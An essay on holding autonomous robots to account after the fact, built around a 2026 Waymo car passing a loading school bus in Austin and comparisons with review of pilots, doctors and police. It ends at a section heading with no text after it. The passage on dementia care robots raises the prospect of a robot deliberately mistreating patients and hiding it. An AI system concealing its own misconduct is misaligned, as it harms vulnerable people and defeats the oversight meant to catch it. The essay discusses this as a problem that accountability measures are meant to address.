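# Accountability and after-the-fact review for autonomous robots acting under uncertainty

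## What it means to hold a robot's decision to account

An autonomous robot is a machine that chooses and carries out physical actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind, and others work in hospitals, factories and homes. These machines often have to act on incomplete information, and some of their choices turn out badly. Holding such a choice to account means that somebody explains afterwards what the machine did and why, to a body that can question the explanation, judge the conduct and impose consequences.

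At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, approached from the opposite direction in clear daylight and was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who give driverless vehicles information or advice from a distance. A fourth vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi,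 Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, as did the vehicle behind it, and there was no crash.

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its signals. Five ordinary passenger vehicles and one Waymo car failed to do so. The five are simple cases because a driver saw the bus, or should have, and drove on. The Waymo car is a harder case because, although the law did not permit it to pass a loading bus, something or someone still had to judge whether the signals were active. A review has to establish whether the car was allowed to make that judgment itself, and whether it did.

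A review also depends on what was recorded. The NTSB worked from video, and the bus had external cameras, some of them installed to catch vehicles that ignore the stop arms. Video of a street can't show what the agent in Michigan had on the screen or why the car sent its query. Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the other vehicles passing the bus prompted the query, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the software was using other drivers' bad behaviour as evidence about the bus, which is a different fault from failing to detect a flashing light. Presumably only Waymo's internal records could confirm what prompted the query.

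Who hears about such an event matters too. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the Austin school district had been reporting Waymo cars that passed its buses since the start of the school year, Waymo had already recalled its software over the fault, and the federal road safety regulator was still examining in November 2026 whether the recall was adequate. Two questions remain, which people tend to treat as one: whether the choice to drive on was reasonable given the information the car and the agent had at the time, and who answers for it.

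Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote staff who respond to requests and offer advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". By that account, the software made the decision in Michigan, relying on a false answer from the remote agent. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pressed this point in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven driverless-vehicle companies it had questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, yet this vehicle followed it.

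The office also wondered whether a slow connection had shown the agent an out-of-date picture. That looks unlikely, because Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its US centres at about 150 milliseconds, and the bus had been standing there long enough for four vehicles to pass it. But the delay could have been longer than the median that morning, and in March the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

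### Discretion, and who gives the account

Discretion is permission to choose among several acceptable actions, including departing from an ordinary rule, without prior approval. A driverless car uses discretion when it crosses a solid line to get round a fallen tree, or when it chooses the moment to cross a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Nobody has discretion to pass a loading school bus. If Waymo's description is accurate, the Austin car did have discretion over whether to act on the answer it got.

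People use the word "accountability" loosely, for everything from openness to good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union and wanted a test strict enough to show whether an official was accountable at all.

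The definition is useful for robots because it is strict enough to exclude things that only look like accountability. Publishing data does not count, because no particular body has to examine it. A company's blog post after an incident does not count either, because the company chooses what to explain and to whom. Approving an action in advance is a form of control, which Bovens treats separately. Accountability concerns past conduct, although actors who expect a bad verdict will often change their behavior beforehand. There must also be a possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

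The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, many of whom can expose a failing and recommend a remedy but must leave enforcement to others. The NTSB is in a similar position, and intends to issue safety recommendations from its Austin investigation. The school district had less power. It could complain and pass judgment, but could do very little by itself to enforce that judgment. When it asked Waymo to stay away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times until the company could be sure its cars would obey the law, Waymo refused, as Shepardson reported.

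Bovens's actors are people or organisations. A car has no sense of obligation and nothing to lose, so a forum has to get an explanation from somebody else. There are many candidates, including the engineers who trained the perception software, whoever worded the prompt, the agent, and the people who trained the agent. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can treat the whole organisation as one actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the rest, or judge each individual by their own actions.

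Bovens thinks individual accountability is the fairest basis for punishment. In Austin, though, the first person held to account would be the agent in Novi, the only person in the chain whose mistake is plain, and who may have been looking at a poor image. Holding the company accountable avoids that, and lets the forum start asking questions without first tracing the fault through the software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for this approach. It builds on Bovens to ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances, and notes that the accountable party can be one that didn't directly cause the harm but can explain it or pay for it. This partly addresses the worry, which philosophers call the responsibility gap, that a machine's choice may leave no one who deserves the blame.

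### Two ways of not knowing

A company whose cars have passed ten thousand parked delivery vans can count how often a door swung open and estimate reasonably well the chance that it will happen at the next van. This is risk in the narrow sense, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, defines the harder case, severe uncertainty, as incomplete knowledge that is difficult to express even as a probability, and argues that autonomous robots involve a great deal of it.

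Her example is a team of robots searching a damaged building for victims after a gas leak. The rescuers can equip them with long-range sensors, which make them slow, or short-range sensors, which make them fast. No method exists for predicting which will work better in this building. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because the designer chooses only a family of models and the data determine the details. Those data often come from laboratories that are tidier than the places where the robot will work.

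Schiaffonati is mostly concerned with what designers don't know about their robot, which is separate from what the robot's software fails to establish about the scene in front of it. The Austin case involved both. A camera system can assign a probability to whether a bus has its signals on, but Waymo may have had no numerical estimate of how the car, prompt and remote agent would behave together on a street where everyone else was ignoring the bus.

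When a robot's decision involved risk, a forum can ask what odds the company assumed and check them against the record. Under severe uncertainty there are no odds to check, so it is better to ask how the robot came to be in that situation and what it could fall back on. Schiaffonati recommends introducing robots gradually and watching them. A rescue robot would start in small buildings with no victims inside and work up from there, with the option of stopping it at any point. She also notes that the people who test a robot are usually the people who built it. In other sciences that would count against the results. In robotics it is hard to avoid, which seems a good reason for the forum to be made up of people who did not build the robot.

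### Why nobody can approve every action first

A moving vehicle travels too far during the time needed for a person to approve each action in advance, so this is not a practical alternative to reviewing decisions afterward. At 35 miles per hour, the limit on East Oltorf Street, a car travels nearly five metres while a question goes out and an answer comes back, with a delay of 150 milliseconds each way. If the person takes two seconds to look and decide, the car travels another 31 metres. Other companies' connections are generally no faster. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected average one-way delays ranging from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and a worst case of 500 at one company.

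There are also too few people to approve every turn and lane change. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which together drove more than four million miles a week. Each agent would have to cover roughly 340 miles of driving per hour.

Robots that only occasionally ask a person for confirmation can still cause a backlog if many of them ask at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a Saturday in December 2025 when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. The company gives no figures for the requests or the waits, so the severity is hard to judge. Asking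 a person works while the questions are rare and unrelated, but a power cut makes every car in the district unsure of the same thing at the same time. Waymo responded by sending its cars more information about outages so that they could proceed "more decisively", which gives them more discretion.

Connections also fail. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that a vehicle that can't reach an agent in time will often make a fallback stop, typically by pulling over. The office pointed out that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without help. Any company that builds in such a stop has given the machine at least one decision to make without human approval.

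Severe uncertainty makes it hard to give the approval even earlier, as a complete set of rules written at the design stage. Schiaffonati gives the ordinary example of a robot moving from one place to another past obstacles that its designers never modelled. If some of the obstacles are round, as many real ones are, the robot's behaviour is almost impossible to predict, because errors in perception, movement and planning all affect it. Testing removes some of those errors, but it can't cover situations that nobody thought of.

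None of this means that robots should stop asking. Conditions in Austin were close to ideal for asking because the car was stationary, the question had a yes-or-no answer, and waiting had few drawbacks, yet the answer was still wrong. Asking for a person's approval shifts the judgment to that person but does not guarantee a better one. It is also unclear how much the machines already decide on their own, since all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their remote staff step in.

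After-the-fact review is an exchange. The robot may act within limits without prior approval, and in return somebody must explain its decisions afterwards to a forum that can narrow that freedom or impose some other penalty. The freedom and the duty therefore go to different parties. A doctor making a judgment call knows she may later have to defend it to a tribunal, but software can't be deterred this way. Any deterrent has to work through the people who write, test and deploy it. Unlike a medical tribunal, these people can correct thousands of machines after a single bad case. But an explanation doesn't undo an injury, so the exchange is a poor one wherever a mistake could kill a child and waiting would take half a minute.

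### Where the idea comes from

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that handing work over to computers was eroding accountability, and she described four barriers to it. When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to see whose contribution caused the harm. Developers talk about "bugs" as if they were unavoidable, so errors no longer seem to be anyone's fault. People blame the computer, as though it could be at fault. And software companies keep the benefits of ownership while disclaiming liability in agreements that customers click through. Cooper and colleagues, who explain and update these barriers, argue that machine learning raises them further because it makes both cause and fault harder to see.

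Some of this applies to the Austin case. By Waymo's description, it is true that "the car decided", but saying so would also be a convenient excuse. Shepardson reports that Waymo partly attributed the earlier passes to a software issue. That is close to the language Nissenbaum distrusted, though Waymo followed it with a recall.

Nissenbaum identified obstacles. An early attempt at machinery for getting past them, in a setting a long way from traffic, came from Cooney, Pashami and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Improper Treatment of Persons with Dementia by Care Robots*. They feared that robots looking after people with dementia might mistreat them, by mistake or even deliberately, and then hide it. The patient might be unable to remember or describe what had happened, so the evidence had to come from elsewhere. They proposed three measures:

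- **Reports.** The robot's interactions go into a shared record built on a blockchain, so that no single unreliable party controls it. The supplier also has to declare what tests the robot has had and what ethical model it runs on.
- **Audits.** Independent systems check on the care from time to time. Sensors in the room, for example, could pick up that a patient is hurt or cold.
- **Deterrents.** Authorities could ban a harmful algorithm, and could sue or fine the company that used it. More strangely, a robot capable of caring about its own survival might have its existence tied to one patient, and end when the patient died.

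The last of these depends on a kind of robot that Cooney and colleagues could only imagine, and it is an odd incentive to build around a dying person. The rest is more practical, but it was only a proposal. Their demonstration, with a robot called Baxter, was about recognising a person's emotions and responding to them, and did not include the record or the audits. They also conceded a weakness of any such scheme: a shared record can cope with some unreliable contributors, but it fails if the robot, the sensors and the human carers all supply the same false information.

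## How pilots, doctors and police officers are trusted to use judgment and reviewed afterwards

Pilots, doctors and police officers have worked for decades under real versions of the reports, audits and deterrents that Cooney and colleagues imagined for care robots. Researchers have measured what these achieve, with mixed results. Aviation has the best safety record, although it is hard to tell how much of that comes from after-the-fact review.

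### Pilots who break a rule

The US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives them the final say over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. Afterwards, the pilot must send a written report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if the agency asks for one.

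Private pilots have to report an emergency deviation in writing only if asked, so one who breaks a rule to get away from icing may never have to write anything down. Airline pilots have a stricter duty under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations and must report any emergency deviation within ten days of returning to their home base, without waiting for a request. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controller as soon as possible and get a new one, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). Someone therefore usually hears about the deviation quickly, even if no written report follows.

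Reports become less detailed under pressure. After Hurricane Katrina, the FAA let each airline send one consolidated report covering all its emergency flights. That was probably sensible, but it meant less explanation of each decision in the week when pilots were making the most unusual ones.

Other people decide later whether a pilot faced an emergency. On the evening of 31 October 1985, William Chritton, a helicopter pilot who had founded an air ambulance company in Missouri, took off in poor weather with a badly injured patient and a paramedic. He followed a highway at low altitude to see the lights on the ground. At the highest point on the road the fog closed in, he turned back, and the helicopter hit a power line. Chritton and the paramedic were injured, and the patient was dead at the scene. The FAA suspended Chritton's licence for 60 days. After hearing eleven witnesses, a judge cut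 the suspension to 20 days but rejected his argument that an emergency excused him.

The D.C. Circuit agreed with the judge in *Chritton v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1989), holding that a pilot cannot rely on an emergency that he could have foreseen and avoided. Chritton had called for a weather briefing before take-off and remarked that the gap between temperature and dew point, a warning of fog, "scares me". The power lines were on his chart, and he knew the road from driving it. The patient's need for a hospital did not qualify, because the emergency has to arise in flight. The tribunal did not have to identify the exact moment when he should have turned round, only to find that he had passed it.

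This test is strict but useful for robots. A driverless car that swerves onto a pavement to avoid a cyclist may have had no better option in the last second. A reviewer who followed *Chritton* would go back further and ask why the car was travelling at that speed, or why it was on that street in that weather. Hindsight bias is a danger here, since anyone who knows that a helicopter crashed will find the fog easy to foresee. Chritton's own words before the flight were better evidence of his state of mind than anything the judges might have supposed.

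People who fly drones have the same discretion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *In-flight emergency* lets a remote pilot break the drone rules as far as an emergency makes necessary, but the pilot must report it on request. It gives this permission to the pilot and has no provision for a drone that decides by itself.

### Pilots who report themselves

Most mistakes in the air never become emergencies, and only the crew may know about them. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport and flew into a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, had no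 system for passing the warning to pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and got very little from it. Pilots did not trust the agency that could punish them, and many believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over handling the reports in April 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

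The procedure has changed little. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened on a form with a detachable strip that carries the person's name. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or accident, and if it does, sends it to the authorities with the name still attached. For all other reports, an analyst removes identifying details, and NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Except in cases of crimes and accidents, the FAA promises not to ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone. NASA bars the analysts from working for the FAA or the airlines.

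Reporting brings a second benefit if the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacks the competence to hold the licence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
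- The person can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days.

The FAA can still put a violation on record when it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported promptly, so "immunity", as people often call this protection, is too strong a word. In a case that reached the U.S. Court of Appeals, a pilot named Merrell had followed an instruction meant for another aircraft. The FAA dropped the penalty because Merrell had filed a timely report, but it kept seeking a ruling that Merrell had carelessly broken the rules.

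The original promise was wider, and the dispute over it is an early example of an argument that recurs in all three professions. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how a single timely report once protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that this would end. He told an audience of aviators that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." Bond said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the promise had blocked another 116. At least one airline had handed out blank report forms and told its pilots to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

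Pilots and controllers replied that people would stop filing reports. The system was receiving more than 5,000 a year, against the 2,000 its designers had expected, and only about 3% related to enforcement. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, reviewed Bond's blocked cases and found that more than a quarter had failed because the agency did not query NASA within the 45 days allowed. In another 40%, the FAA's equipment or procedures were at fault.

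They settled on a compromise that protects only the person who files a report, requires that person to prove they filed it, and lets the FAA continue investigating. Nobody tested whether narrower protection would reduce reporting. But the prediction that reporting would collapse looks wrong in retrospect, since NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. The comparison is rough because air traffic has grown a great deal since 1979 and filing online is easier than mailing a form. Still, people seem willing to report their own mistakes without a promise that covers everyone in the cockpit.

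It is harder to tell what the reports achieve. NASA counts over 2.3 million reports and more than 8,150 safety alerts. It says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* makes clear that NASA does not check whether the reports are true. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter operators, similarly concluded that data from its own voluntary programme help direct attention to where risk is concentrated but are not yet good enough to measure how much the risk has changed. It would be just as difficult to judge a fleet of robots by the number of voluntarily reported near misses, because a rise might mean more danger or more willingness to report.

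### Investigations without blame

International rules separate finding the causes of an aircraft crash from assigning blame for it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains this principle in *Annex 13* to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Under the annex, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), keeps that objective.

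ICAO rules require each country to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. Investigators get immediate, unrestricted access to the evidence and work separately from any court or disciplinary body. They may not release cockpit voice recordings, witness statements or private medical details for other purposes unless a national authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations. ICAO's reason is that witnesses will keep quiet if they expect their statements to be used in court. In exchange, the public gets a final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

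The annex also covers serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable but didn't happen. ICAO notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". By that reasoning, a near miss deserves the same scrutiny as a crash, which is roughly how the NTSB treated the Waymo car in Austin.

Investigating accidents and judging pilots can be kept separate within one agency. An NTSB judge and then the full board heard Chritton's case, and the NTSB also investigates accidents without assigning blame. ICAO accepts this arrangement in principle, provided that different experts do the two jobs. A pilot talking to an NTSB investigator might still reasonably see little difference between the two roles.

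Countries also often fail to complete the reviews they have agreed to carry out. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports they owed on accidents between 2019 and 2023. IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation, puts the number of accidents at 203, so about 75 had no completed report. Completion rates ranged from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States. The United States is one of the more productive countries. Its National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025 and issued 131 new safety recommendations.

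A criminal inquiry into the January 2024 runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda Airport began while the wreckage was still smouldering, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). ICAO has no authority over national courts, as the Flight Safety Foundation points out, so its annex on accident investigation cannot guarantee that evidence stays out of a trial. Some countries try to settle beforehand which material investigators will protect. The UK government publishes an agreement between its accident investigators and prosecutors that lists this material, including witness statements and draft reports.

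Flying has become safer under this system. IATA counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in the five years to 2025, against one for every 3.5 million in the five years to 2016. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also changed over that time, and nobody has isolated how much no-blame investigation contributed. The case for it rests more on examples like TWA 514, where somebody clearly already had the missing information.

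### Doctors, and who sets their standard

Pilots have written rules to depart from, but much of medicine has none. A licensed doctor may choose among treatments without asking anyone except the patient, and must record what they found and did. When the choice turns out badly, courts need another standard to judge it by, and English courts took theirs from the medical profession.

John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London hospital in 1954. The doctor gave no muscle relaxant, the staff did not hold Bolam down, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed at the time about both precautions, partly because relaxants carried a small risk of death. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even though other doctors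 would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

Taken literally, this rule allows a profession to excuse anything that enough of its members do. The House of Lords limited it in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital had trouble breathing. A nurse called for a doctor twice, but none came before his heart stopped and his brain was damaged. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that would have been proper. The Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, and should check that the experts weighed the risks against the benefits. They expected such rejections to be rare, and the boy's family lost.

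*Bolam* would suit driverless cars poorly. It works, as far as it does, because many thousands of doctors have no stake in the defendant's case. If only a handful of companies run driverless fleets, a "responsible body of opinion" could amount to competitors vouching for one another's practices. *Bolitho* transfers better, because a forum could ask any company to show that it had weighed the risk of waiting against the risk of proceeding, and could reject the answer if it made no sense.

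Most review of doctors happens outside court. In morbidity and mortality conferences, hospital doctors present deaths and complications to their colleagues and discuss what they might have done differently. *Discussion of Medical Errors in Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) covers 332 case presentations that observers attended at four US teaching hospitals. In surgery, 72% of the cases involved an adverse event and 42% involved an error that had caused one. In internal medicine the figures were 37% and 18%, and outside speakers took up much of the time. In both specialties, doctors seldom used plain words for an error or admitted to one of their own.

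Formal peer review has more force, because a hospital can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise there. US states generally keep the proceedings out of malpractice trials, and a 1986 federal law shields reviewers who act in good faith from damages. The law also requires hospitals to report to a national data bank when they restrict a doctor for more than 30 days. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009) that nearly half of US hospitals had never made such a report in about 17 years. Small hospitals may have had little to report, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a share. A restriction of 30 days or less does not appear in the data bank, which gives both hospitals and doctors a reason to prefer one.

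Voluntary reporting inside hospitals also misses most harm. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital incident reporting systems had captured about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered, often because staff did not think the event was something to report.

### When patients sue

That leaves malpractice claims as the outside check, and the best-known evidence on them comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study. It took a random sample of about 31,000 patients from 51 New York hospitals in 1984. Trained screeners checked the records for signs of trouble, such as an unplanned return to surgery. Two doctors then independently reviewed each flagged record and judged whether treatment had injured the patient and whether negligence was the cause. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (1991), Brennan, Leape and colleagues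 reported injuries from treatment in 3.7% of hospital stays and attributed a little over a quarter of them to negligence.

*Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) then matched the same patients to the state's malpractice claims. Eight of the 280 patients with negligent injuries had filed a claim, or about 1.5% after weighting for the sample design. For most of the claims in the sample, the reviewers had found no negligent injury in the patient's records.

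The reviewers had only the records to go on and often disagreed with each other about negligence, so some of those apparently baseless claims may have been sound. But Brennan, Sox and Burstin (1996) followed up the 46 claims that had closed by the end of 1995 and found that the severity of the patient's disability predicted payment, while negligence did not. Although the sample is small, the finding is hard to explain away. It is what one would expect if outcome bias led people to pay for bad results instead of bad decisions.

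*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), a later and larger study, reports results more favorable to the courts. Doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and found that about 37% involved no error. Of those, 72% ended without payment, while 73% of the claims involving an injury from error were paid. Wrong outcomes went against patients more often than against doctors. The process took five years on average, and for every dollar of compensation the parties spent another 54 cents on lawyers, experts and administration. The system therefore sorts the claims it receives tolerably well, but at great expense. The larger failure is that so few valid claims are brought, which no improvement in the courtroom would fix.

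### Police officers and the reasonable officer

Police officers have discretion over whether to stop, search or arrest someone and how much force to use. US departments generally require a written report when an officer uses force, but each department decides how much force requires a report, and contributing to the FBI's national use-of-force data is voluntary. A supervisor usually reviews the report first. Internal investigators, a civilian board, a prosecutor or a civil court may then examine the incident.

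The courts' standard comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, asked a friend to drive him to a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. Officer Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car, though nothing had happened in the shop. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham and ignored his explanation, and he was left with a broken foot and other injuries.

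In Graham v. Connor, the Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, "rather than with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". They should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. The officer's private motives do not matter. The Court stressed that officers often make split-second judgments in tense and uncertain situations, which is a fair description of some encounters but fits Graham's less well.

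For decades the lower courts disagreed about how much of a police encounter to consider. Some applied a "moment of threat" rule and considered only the seconds in which the officer was in danger. *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) arose from a traffic stop over unpaid tolls near Houston. Ashtian Barnes's car began to move, Officer Roberto Felix jumped onto the doorsill, and about two seconds later he fired the first of two shots that killed Barnes. Under the "moment of threat" rule, the lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car, and ruled for him.

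The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach. Justice Kagan wrote that a court has to consider the whole encounter, with no fixed time limit, because earlier events shape how a reasonable officer would interpret later ones. Those events can help an officer's case, as when a threat ten minutes earlier makes an ambiguous movement look dangerous, or hurt it, as when ten minutes of calm conversation make the same movement look harmless.

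The Court did not decide whether an officer should be held responsible for creating the danger, in this case by jumping onto the car. Aviation law has long held pilots responsible for emergencies they create, and Chritton lost because he had flown himself into one. A police officer who created the danger might still win. That seems the weakest part of the police standard as a model for machines, because much of a robot's safety comes from avoiding situations in which every remaining option is bad.

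Individual officers face limited consequences even when a court finds the force excessive. Under qualified immunity, an officer owes no damages unless earlier law had clearly established that the conduct was unlawful. Officers rarely pay even when they lose. *Police Indemnification* (Schwartz, 2014) found that in 44 large US jurisdictions between 2006 and 2011, officers personally contributed 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs received, and their employers paid the rest. A department that pays has an incentive to retrain or dismiss the officer, though that incentive may be weak if the money comes from a general city budget.

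### What body cameras changed

Body cameras seemed like an inexpensive way to make officers behave better, since they would know they were being recorded, and to spare reviewers from choosing between two accounts. In an early experiment in Rialto, California, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) randomly assigned 988 shifts to be worked with or without cameras, and found about twice as many uses of force on the shifts without them. But Rialto had only 54 front-line officers, and the same officers worked both kinds of shift.

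The Washington, D.C. trial was much bigger. In *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear a camera or not, and followed them for at least seven months. They compared recorded uses of force, civilian complaints, arrests and what happened to charges in court. None of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

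The Washington results may understate what body cameras can do. Officers with and without them often attended the same incidents, which would blur any difference. The city's police had also been through years of federally supervised reform of their use of force, so there may have been less to improve than elsewhere. But later reviews haven't supported the early optimism about cameras. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) pooled 30 studies in *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officers and Citizen Behavior* and found no consistent effect on force, with some sign of fewer complaints. Complaints can fall because officers behave better, or because people with weak or exaggerated grievances drop them once they learn of the footage, and it's impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

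A recording does little by itself because it doesn't come with a body responsible for examining it. Police departments tend to pull footage after a complaint or a serious use of force, and most of it goes unwatched. Driverless cars already record far more than any officer's camera, so the Washington result is a warning against assuming that a good log provides most of the accountability they need.

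### The case against deference, and the reply

The three regimes differ most in the standard they apply and in who pays for a bad decision.

| | Pilots | Doctors | Police officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discretion** | May break flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires | May choose among treatments, with the patient's consent | May choose whether to stop or arrest, and how much force to use |
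| **Record or report** | Flight recorders on larger aircraft; a written report on request, or within ten days for airline crews; voluntary reports to NASA | Medical record for every patient; hospital incident reports, most of them missing | Force reports under local rules; body-camera footage in many departments |
| **Reviewers** | FAA, judges, and a separate no-blame investigator | Colleagues, hospital committees, licensing boards, courts | Supervisors, internal investigators, civilian boards, prosecutors, courts |
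| **Standard** | Could a prudent pilot have foreseen and avoided the emergency? | Would a responsible body of doctors accept it, on logical grounds? | Would a reasonable officer on the scene have done it, given the whole encounter? |
| **Consequences** | Suspension or fine, which a timely report can prevent | Restricted practice; damages, usually through an insurer | Discipline, rarely prosecution; damages, almost always from the employer |
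| **Evidence** | Fatal accidents have become rarer, for several reasons at once | About 1.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim in New York in 1984 | Cameras made no measurable difference in Washington |

All of these arrangements defer to the professional to some degree, and critics object, with ample evidence, that deference protects bad conduct along with good. *Bolam* protects a doctor whose methods most colleagues have abandoned, as long as a responsible minority still uses them. Peer-review privilege can keep an injured patient from learning what the hospital concluded about the surgeon. Until 2025, the moment-of-threat rule allowed courts to ignore everything an officer had done to create the threat. Bond similarly complained in 1979 that some pilots had broken rules in plain view and escaped punishment by filing a form.

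Defenders reply that people who fear punishment protect themselves, to the public's detriment. The FAA now accepts that enforcement can inhibit the open exchange of information, and it often prefers correction to penalties. Medicine offers an unusually clean test, because patients on active duty in the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, while their families can. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared the two groups and found that immunity from suits cut the cost of inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to lead to some tests and treatment that help nobody, though fewer than doctors' complaints might suggest.

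*Policing the Police* (Devi and Fryer, 2020) studied government investigations of US police departments and found mixed results. Homicides tended to fall after an investigation began if no viral incident had come before it. In five cities where a viral incident had come first, homicides rose by almost 900 in total over two years. Devi and Fryer think the most likely reason is that officers abruptly stopped doing much of their work. Outside scrutiny seems to have led to defensive policing when it came during a public uproar, but it did not do so by itself.

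The reply supports less than its defenders usually claim. It is a good argument for protecting what people say about their mistakes, but a much weaker one for going easy on the mistakes themselves. The 1979 compromise kept the two reasonably distinct. The FAA cannot use a pilot's report, but it can act on what a controller saw, and accidents and deliberate violations get no waiver. The University of Michigan's hospitals went further with openness, telling patients about errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that new claims there fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling across Michigan at the time, but openness at least didn't bring the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers tend to predict.

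Fear of suspension can keep a pilot from reporting a mistake, but a car's software logs its bad decisions along with its good ones. Most of the reason for offering protection therefore does not apply to the machine's own record. It still applies to the remote agent who gave a wrong answer, and to the engineer who knew about a fault and must decide whether to put it in an email. The company is a harder case, because it has a pilot's reasons for silence and, unlike a pilot, owns the recorder.

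## How a robot decides whether to act, ask or stop

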